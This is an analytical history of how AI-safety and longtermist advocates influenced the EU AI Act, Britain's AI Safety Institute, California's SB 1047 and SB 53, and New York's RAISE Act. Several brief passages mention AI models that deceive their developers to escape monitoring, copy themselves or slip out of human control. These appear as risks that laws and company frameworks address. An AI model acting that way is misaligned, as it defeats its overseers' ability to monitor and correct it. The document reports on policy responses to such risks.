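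### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI was worried about the Act well before it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Records published in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) show that its staff met Commission officials in June 2022 and sent them a seven-page paper that September. OpenAI did not want the Act to treat GPT-3 and similar systems as high-risk by default, so someone was probably already proposing this.

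National diplomats had also approved the Council's text on 18 November, twelve days before ChatGPT launched, so the Act would very probably have covered general-purpose AI in some form without it. But the coverage might have been thin, since the Council had put off the hard questions and did not single out the most powerful models.

After ChatGPT's launch, members of the European Parliament took the lead on the subject. In March 2023 the Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. By June the Parliament had settled on separate, lighter duties for "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted by developers to many tasks. China issued rules on generative AI that July, which suggests that ChatGPT could prompt regulation without help from longtermists.

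### Who had access

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) gives the best picture of the companies' lobbying. The Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, but it counted meetings that officials had declared. Members of the Parliament reported 277 meetings on AI in 2023, up to mid-October, and 185 of them were with companies or trade associations. Senior Commission officials had 97, of which 84 were with industry, including ten with Google, and 12 were with civil society.

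Meta sent governments a 134-page document that set its preferred wording beside each institution's version of the AI Act. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts, and both Microsoft and Google opposed having to disclose copyrighted training material.

The Future Society, a nonprofit registered in Boston, was far smaller. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), which reproduces data from the EU transparency register, lists four people working on EU policy, equivalent to two full-time staff. The group's 2023 budget was €1.99 million, including €365,000 from FLI. That grant is its documented tie to longtermism. The register lists seven meetings with senior Commission officials, but two entries seem to be the same video call about an unrelated subject. Three of the other five meetings took place before the final deal on the Act, including two on 23 and 30 November 2023,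 when the rules on foundation models were in danger.

Budgets are harder to compare. The technology sector declared €113 million in lobbying costs, but that figure covered every EU digital law. Nonprofits have not had to declare a lobbying budget since September 2021. FLI's entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists about €38.5 million in donations for 2025, nearly all from one donor, the Lightcone Foundation. It lists FLI's spending on lobbying in Germany as zero.

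Access brought mixed results. Sarah Chander of EDRi told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for" when the Parliament dropped an amendment that would have made many text and image generators high-risk. But NEWS.am summarises a Politico report that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to FLI. These accounts can both be right, because the companies avoided the high-risk label but failed to keep general-purpose models out of the law.

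### The fight of November 2023

By October 2023 negotiators from the three institutions were considering extra duties for a top tier of "very capable foundation models". The Future Society, which had recommended a tiered approach in September, probably welcomed the idea, but the Parliament's June text already had tiers. Microsoft also wanted the law to cover only the most capable models, while Google wanted the top tier removed.

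Then France, Germany and Italy rejected all binding rules on foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties, according to the Euractiv story carried in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2023). Agence Europe reported that developers would have published technical descriptions of their models, including the results of bias studies. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the proposal.

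The French government wanted to protect Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded that spring. Cédric O, a former digital minister who advised Mistral, had argued that the rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Germany similarly wanted to protect Aleph Alpha. The Future of Life Institute attacked the three governments' plan in its statement *Protect the EU AI Act*, calling voluntary codes "weak substitutes for mandatory regulation". The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

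Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. It kept binding duties and penalties but gave the three governments part of what they wanted by letting companies use a code of practice to show that they comply.

### What the Act requires

Articles 51 to 55 divide general-purpose models into two groups. Every developer must document its model, give information to firms that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

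Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. They must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add other models or change the threshold. Unlike Biden's order, the Act lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw a model.

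The threshold is a tenth of Biden's and close to the estimated training computation of GPT-4, so European officials apparently meant to cover models already on sale. It doesn't seem to have come from RAND or GovAI, which had favoured 10²⁶. FLI's draft articles of 2022 had no compute threshold.

*FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) lists FLI's requests in the last round of negotiations, and the table compares them with the final Act.

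| FLI's request, July 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|
| The same duties for all general-purpose systems | Basic duties for nearly all models, and heavier ones for those with systemic risk |
| Checks on customers throughout a product's life | None |
| Assessment by an outside body before release | Developers responsible for testing their own models |
| No escape for developers who declare high-risk uses off limits | Duties on models apply whatever uses the developer declares |
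| A new EU agency to coordinate enforcement | An AI Office inside the Commission |

FLI clearly got only its fourth request, though it got part of the first and the last. Its requests for outside assessment and customer checks, which would have constrained developers most, failed.

The Act's preamble mentions some dangers that longtermists stress, including models that copy themselves and loss of human control, alongside discrimination, disinformation and major accidents. Much of that list closely follows a voluntary code that the G7 governments issued in October 2023, so if longtermists influenced the list, they probably did so through the companies and governments that worked on the code.

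Leaders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) say in its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) that they "helped shape" the Act through years of work. The claim is fair if it means that FLI kept general-purpose AI on the agenda in 2021 and 2022, when the subject had little public attention. There is much less evidence that FLI determined what the final articles require.

### The code of practice and the push for delay

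The Act left much of the detail to the code of practice. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,000 people took part, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of the group on how companies govern risk internally. This was a more direct role than any longtermist grantee had in writing the Act.

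FLI's main demand, as stated in the German register, was that the code should require checks by qualified, independent third parties (Bundestag's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025)). The final code, published in July 2025, asks developers of models with systemic risk to use independent evaluators, but exempts models similar to ones already shown to be safe and developers that cannot find anyone qualified. FLI thus regained part of what it had lost in 2023, though only in a voluntary document. The code also names loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

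Companies objected to the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft eventually signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

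In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. In November the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" to simplify the EU's digital laws. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) traces parts of the proposal to requests from large technology companies. The Omnibus proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months and left the duties in Articles 51 to 55 largely intact.

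Those duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them a year later. FLI is now working on the enforcement rules. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) comments on how the Commission should evaluate models and act against companies that break the rules. Few groups have the staff for this dull work, but it may matter more than another open letter.

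### Britain's taskforce and its advisers

The British government moved faster because it was not writing a law. In April 2023 it announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, according to Computer Weekly. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a meeting in Downing Street the following month between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The joint statement afterwards mentioned "existential threats". Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed such a threat, according to the New Statesman (2026).

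By September the UK government had renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its job was to test the most advanced models so that AI companies would not be "marking their own homework", as the government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) put it.

That month Politico reported on the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's plans, including people and organisations tied to effective altruism. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) names Paul Christiano, the former Open Philanthropy adviser, who sat on the taskforce's advisory board and whose Alignment Research Center was one of its partners. It also names David Krueger, one of the taskforce's two expert researchers, who had mentored people for 80,000 Hours and received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. Byline Times does not say what the money was for, but sums of that size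 usually pay for research.

The article drew on an investigation by The Citizens (2023), a journalism nonprofit that also objected to the taskforce's links with technology companies. Matt Clifford, the board's vice-chair, had co-founded an investment firm whose backers included Hassabis. The science ministry did not respond to Byline Times. The taskforce's progress report had said only that appointments would follow the ministry's normal policy on conflicts of interest.

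Despite these ties, effective altruists did not dominate the board. Three of its seven members were national security officials, including the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. These officials had their own reasons to worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### The Bletchley summit

In June 2023, Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety, a week after hundreds of scientists and executives signed the statement on extinction. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that before the summit he pressed other countries to recognise that AI could cause "catastrophic harm".

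In an open letter two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, including the Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, protested that the summit had shut out the workers and communities AI was most likely to affect and neglected harm already happening. The Institute for Government (2023) also noted criticism of the narrow guest list and the focus on hypothetical risks. The government had by then dismissed an independent board of eight experts once expected to scrutinise the public sector's use of algorithms, according to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. The dismissal gave the complaint some force, because officials were recruiting experts on future dangers at the time.

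The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. It referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", close to the wording Sunak wanted. It also covered bias and privacy, but did not mention extinction. Leading companies made a voluntary commitment to let governments test new models, and Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

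Longtermists' research and warnings probably helped persuade Sunak to make catastrophic risk the summit's theme. But he had also heard those warnings directly from company heads, and he wanted Britain to lead on something after leaving the EU. Sunak took a paid role as a senior adviser to Anthropic more than a year after he left office, but this is not evidence about why he held the summit. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments gave its advice on the role in *Business Appointment Application* (2025).

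### The institute today, and the missing law

In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or free speech. The change narrowed its focus towards cyberattacks, weapons and crime, which suited security officials, but the institute kept its research on loss of control over AI.

The institute tests powerful models before companies release them. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that in 2026 it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The article is favourable to the institute, and Luke Cavanaugh was a fellow at GovAI when he co-wrote it. The institute also supports the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts.

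Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech of July 2024 repeated the aim without naming a bill. Britain still had no such law when Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. Economic growth had become the priority, and ministers did not want to get ahead of the Trump administration, which opposed new rules on American AI companies. The New Statesman reported that Hassabis addressed Keir Starmer's cabinet in November 2024, this time presenting AI as a solution to the government's problems. *Code Dependency* (Shearer and Davies, 2025) describes Labour's early rhetoric on AI as "bullish and deferential".

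### Two routes to influence

In Brussels, outsiders can compare an advocate's proposal with successive drafts of the law and check at least some meetings in a register, although the final negotiations are secret. London had no bill, so the best evidence of influence there is who was appointed. Jade Leung, who had helped lead GovAI at Oxford before joining OpenAI, became the institute's chief technology officer and, in 2025, also Starmer's AI adviser. Geoffrey Irving was the institute's chief scientist before he led Resolution, the alignment research group that Coefficient Giving funds.

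These ties are stronger than any known among the officials who wrote the AI Act, but the institute has less formal power. Its staff can tell a developer about a dangerous flaw they find in a model, but they cannot make the developer fix it or even hand over the next model. Officials in Brussels can demand information and impose fines, under rules that longtermist groups influenced less.

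## State laws in California and New York

California's legislature is unusually open about who is behind a bill. An outside organisation that proposes a bill, helps to draft it and lobbies for it can become its official sponsor, and committee staff name the sponsors in their published analyses. The public record therefore shows which groups worked on Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have made California the first American state to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

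### Who sponsored SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco best known for his housing bills, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. He had been going to evening discussions about AI in the city in 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, which draws on anonymous supporters of the bill. That year he also published an outline and asked three organisations to help him turn it into a law.

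One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. The center's documented tie to longtermism is the roughly $10 million it had received from Open Philanthropy. Another was Encode Justice, a youth group that teenagers founded to campaign on AI. The last was Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wants the public to share in the benefits of AI. It contributed the idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Astral Codex Ten, a blog written by a member of the AI safety movement, describes the group as an outsider to that movement.

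People disagree about how much of the bill the sponsors wrote. Brandon Gorrell (2024), in the online magazine Pirate Wires, says the Action Fund wrote it "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, said the fund gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Sponsors in Sacramento often supply the first draft, so the two accounts may not differ much.

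### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The operations threshold came from Biden's executive order. From 2027, a state agency could have changed that threshold but not the $100 million one.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered comparable harm caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime.

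Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and write a safety plan explaining how it would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to run the tests and put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

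SB 1047 also required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill therefore included versions of three measures that RAND's Jeff Alstott had wanted in Biden's order but had not fully got: identity checks, compulsory security and a way to hold back unsafe models.

The shutdown requirement caused the most confusion. Early drafts could be read as making developers responsible for shutting down copies of a model that other people had downloaded, which would have made it almost impossible to publish the model's weights. Amendments in June narrowed the requirement to training runs and copies under the developer's own control, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

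Developers who publish weights still had reason to worry, because the bill also required them to take reasonable care over modified copies. Customers can change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on new data. The committee's staff cited OpenAI's guidance that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 words and word-pieces, were enough to start having an effect. According to a leaked figure, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion, about 65 million times as many. Someone could therefore remove a model's safeguards for very little money, and the original developer might be held responsible for the consequences.

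For a first violation, the attorney general could have sued for up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later violations, up to 30%. Courts could also have awarded damages. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, they would have considered the quality of its safety plan and how it compared with competitors' plans.

### Anthropic and the August amendments

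The bill was stricter until mid-August. In July Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written. It mainly objected that the state could punish a company for an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong, when nobody yet knew what a good plan looked like. It wanted companies to design and publish their own plans, face penalties for lying about them, and share liability if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe.

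Wiener accepted many of these suggestions. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes. The state could now seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The amendments dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave some of its work to an existing agency. Executives no longer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a model had no duties under the bill.

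The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the standard that American courts already apply in negligence cases. Developers would have had to behave as a sensible developer would, rather than provide assurance that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk.

The bill did not include every change Anthropic had requested. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic wanted extended to 15 days, and the identity checks on cloud customers, which Anthropic wanted removed. On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic (2024) added that it was not certain. Amodei thought that serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away and doubted that Congress would act in time.

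Supporters counted this as an endorsement, but it was lukewarm. Anthropic has closer ties to effective altruism than any other large AI company, yet it had just spent a month weakening a bill sponsored by a longtermist grantee. This is evidence against treating the company and the advocacy groups as one lobby.

### The charge against Hendrycks

Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that makes tools for testing AI models. It launched publicly in July 2024, while the bill was before the Assembly. Gorrell accused him of a possible conflict of interest because Hendrycks was promoting a bill that would require testing and audits while owning part of a company that might sell the tools for them.

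Hendrycks replied that the audits would check whether companies had done what they promised, much as an accountancy firm would, and that Gray Swan had no plans to offer them. This only partly answered the charge, because a developer could still have bought Gray Swan's tools to carry out its safety plan. On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Fortune (2024) also reported the decision, and Astral Codex Ten valued his stake at about $20 million.

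The original complaint was fair, since legislators ought to know when a bill's advocates may profit from it. But Hendrycks gave up the shares a month before the final votes, and he had been warning about AI risk long before he had a financial interest in the issue. Some of the bill's opponents had much larger financial interests in its failure.

### Opponents and supporters

The loudest opponent was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies. It set up a website urging Californians to write to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of the campaign, reports that the firm also hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist.

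In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would burden start-ups, drive developers out of California and unlawfully interfere with trade between states. Some of its complaints were sound, and the August amendments dealt with several of them, including the perjury clause and the lack of a minimum cost for fine-tuning. But the firm was wrong to warn that at least three models already exceeded the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It had counted the models' original training, whereas the threshold applied to extra training of a model that was already covered, and no such model existed.

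OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports that OpenAI argued AI rules should come from the federal government. Wiener answered that the company had not criticised any of the bill's provisions. He had a point, but someone can reasonably think a law is sensible and still prefer that Congress pass it.

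Opposition from Democrats in Congress probably hurt the bill more. Eight California members of the House wrote to Newsom on 15 August. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, wrote again four days later, saying the amendments had not changed their minds. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued that the science of testing models was too immature to support such a law and that the bill put speculative misuse ahead of harms such as scams and fake pornography. Lofgren had made a similar complaint about evidence in the House committee's letter on NIST's planned grants. She and Eshoo also said they would support CalCompute, whistleblower protections and public reporting.

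Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill, citing Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford who had argued in Fortune that it would damage open-source development. Astral Codex Ten points out that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's start-up, which neither Li's article nor Pelosi's statement mentioned.

The Assembly committee's June list of the bill's supporters had about 40 names, many of them AI safety groups or small technology firms. It included Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, and The Future Society, which had also lobbied on the EU's AI Act, as well as the state council of the Service Employees International Union and the Latino Community Foundation. The opponents were mostly business associations, including one for companies that supply traffic barriers. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA later backed the bill. The union's main concern was AI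 that copies its members' voices and likenesses.

### The veto

The bill passed easily. The Senate approved an earlier version 32–1. Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final votes as 48–16 in the Assembly on 28 August and 30–9 in the Senate the next day.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, which thezvi reproduces in full in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he said that covering only the largest models might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used for something risky, such as making critical decisions, or something trivial. But he accepted that there was a problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

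The bill's supporters did not believe Newsom. Thezvi, who had campaigned for it, argued that a broader bill would have been even likelier to fail, and that Newsom had given in to the industry or acted on his presidential ambitions. Astral Codex Ten suspects the influence of Ron Conway, a technology investor who had helped Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. Neither account has direct evidence of what changed Newsom's mind, if anything did. However, a year later he signed a bill that also covered only the largest models, so that limit is unlikely to have been his decisive objection.

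### SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and two other academics, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, would help the state develop better rules. Their group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect incident reports, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also favoured outside evaluation of models. The group thought policymakers should take account of plausible dangers even if nobody had observed them yet, which was closer to Wiener's position than many of his opponents had expected.

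Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53. At first it contained little more than CalCompute and whistleblower protection, two parts of SB 1047 that Lofgren and Eshoo had liked. He added transparency and incident-reporting requirements after the experts issued their report. Shortly before the final vote, he removed a requirement for independent audits.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists two of the earlier bill's sponsors, Economic Security California Action and Encode (which had dropped "Justice" from its name). In place of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, it lists the Secure AI Project, whose chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had written the 2013 thesis on the far future and later run FTX's Future Fund. The Secure AI Project has a more direct link to longtermist philosophy than any other sponsor of a state AI law.

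Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in early September 2025. OpenAI did not, and had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to similar federal or European rules. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records that the Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, a year to the day after the veto. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he called it a blueprint for other states in his signing statement.

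The table compares SB 1047, as the legislature passed it, with the law that Newsom signed. GovBuddy's *SB 53* carries the law's full text.

| Subject | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025, signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
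| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Company decides most of the content, then must publish and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; company publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down its copies | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement; company says whether it used outside evaluators |
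| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Mainly employees who work on catastrophic risk |
| Cloud customers | Identity checks | No requirement |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | Plan for a public cluster | Plan for a public cluster |

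Advocates gave up nearly every provision that could have forced a company to make a model safer. SB 1047 would have let a court decide that a developer's precautions were inadequate. Under SB 53, the attorney general can penalise a company for failing to publish or follow its safety plan, or for misleading the public, but not for having a weak plan.

They did gain a rule that large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only inside the company, which SB 1047 did not specifically require. Under the new law, developers must also report any case in which a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. AI safety researchers had worried for years about this kind of deception, which was probably unfamiliar to most legislators.

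SB 53 closely resembles what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. Companies publish plans of their own design, the state punishes dishonesty, and the reporting deadline is 15 days, as Anthropic had suggested. Its main omission is the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Anthropic may have influenced the law, but there were other possible sources. The governor's experts had also recommended transparency, the EU's code of practice already called for similar documents, and 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024. By 2025, a law requiring such frameworks added little to what the leading companies had already agreed to do.

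### OpenAI's subpoenas to Encode

In August 2025, while the legislature was still considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin's home. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, which Calvin had joined after leaving the Action Fund. The subpoenas were part of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk was trying to stop OpenAI from becoming a more conventional company. Encode was not a party to the case, but it had filed a brief supporting Musk's request to block the change.

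OpenAI sent similar demands to at least six other nonprofits that had criticised it, asking about their contacts with Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. It also asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025).

Calvin, who had refused to hand over the documents, made the matter public in October, after Newsom had signed the bill. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and said Musk did not fund Encode. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that several groups had begun opposing the company's restructuring after Musk sued, which raised questions about who was paying them and whether they were working together. He said subpoenas were a normal part of litigation, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had sought to make it consistent with other rules.

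Kwon's explanation fits the questions about Musk, since Encode had taken his side in court. It is much less convincing for the request about SB 53, which had no obvious bearing on OpenAI's corporate structure. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the episode "doesn't seem great". No public evidence shows that the subpoenas changed the bill, but the lawyers' time alone could be a serious cost for a nonprofit with a handful of staff.

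### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had by then passed a stricter bill. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the Assembly, wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, and both houses passed it on 12 June 2025. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and used to work at the data company Palantir. The bill's supporters included Encode, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

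The RAISE Act resembled SB 1047 but had no audit or shutdown requirements. Developers of the largest models had to write safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

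Technology companies and investors then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for six months. An industry super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections, also chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) reports that the PAC's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, portrayed Bores as a tool of the effective altruism movement. Bores told Weigel that his opponents seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman". In Weigel's account, Vlasto cited no job, grant or statement tying Bores to the movement.

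Governor Hochul wanted to replace the whole text of New York's bill with that of California's SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes how legislators accepted SB 53 as the base and then negotiated some of their own measures back in. In her approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025), Hochul complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the bill on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump issued an order against state AI laws.

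New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it the following year. The amendments to the RAISE Act removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, most duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reports that the changes followed lobbying by the technology industry. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result while asking for a federal law.

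In both states, legislators passed a bill that would have let the government act against a dangerous model, but the Democratic governor agreed only to one that made companies describe their precautions. The advocates were much better at persuading legislators than governors. Governors have more reason to worry about companies leaving the state, and a company that wants to stop a bill needs to convince only the governor.

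### The laws in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic had published a compliance framework for it the month before. The first public dispute came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had also received one of OpenAI's subpoenas, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or escaping control, and that the company had not put them in place.

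OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read its framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it had no clear evidence of this. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute exposed a weakness in SB 53, since companies write their own rules and can make them vague. Without the law, however, the framework would have been a voluntary promise, and nobody could have accused OpenAI of acting illegally.

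Only the attorney general can bring such a case. Outsiders cannot yet tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are confidential and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

According to Alston & Bird, New York's RAISE Act was to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed the original text. The amendments moved the date, and Eden expects the law to apply from 1 January 2027.

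### Were the arguments longtermist?

The public case for these laws rested almost entirely on harm to people now alive. SB 1047's opening findings mentioned weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, not future generations. The Action Fund's letter to the Assembly committee cited the safety of California's citizens, national security and the benefits of AI, and Amodei wrote about the next three years.

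The committee's staff quoted the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and described "existential risks" as a reason for urgency. But they did not make the longtermist argument that extinction would be especially bad because it might prevent trillions of future lives.

A legislator could reject longtermism and still support every clause of SB 53, including its definition of harm. The law applies to catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Someone concerned only with humanity's long-run survival would have little reason to set the threshold so low, except that smaller disasters may give warning of larger ones.

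Longtermists still had considerable influence on these laws. Their funders had supported one of SB 1047's sponsors, and Beckstead led one of SB 53's sponsors. The provisions on models that act on their own or deceive their developers came from a field of research that longtermist funding had helped build. Beckstead asked legislators to worry about the next few years, though he may well have cared about the distant future too.

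## The attempts to bar state AI laws

In May 2025, before California or New York had a law on frontier models, Republicans in the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years. AI safety advocates, who had mostly been asking for new rules, now had to defend the states' power to make them. Most of their allies had other concerns, such as protecting children, musicians and states' rights.

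### Preemption without a replacement

A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also forbid states from regulating a subject at all. Both are forms of preemption. In 1990, for instance, Congress created national standards for food labels. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed how Congress had handled new technologies over the past century and concluded that it does not usually preempt state laws without replacing them with a federal rule.

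The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws included no federal rules to replace them. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon, who proposed a "learning period" in 2024. Early in 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz asked the Trump administration to override state laws. Google wanted a national framework for frontier models instead, and OpenAI wanted a purely voluntary one. A lobbyist told Obsolete that most of the industry feared a ban without federal rules would look too greedy, and that Andreessen Horowitz was behind the push for one.

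Obsolete also describes California's SB 1047, the advocates' most ambitious state bill, as a likely inspiration for the attempt to bar state AI laws.

### The link to broadband money

The House committee's text, quoted by the Center for American Progress, barred states from enforcing any law regulating "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The House passed President Trump's budget bill, which included the ban, by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. By then the drafters had exempted laws with criminal penalties from the ban, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

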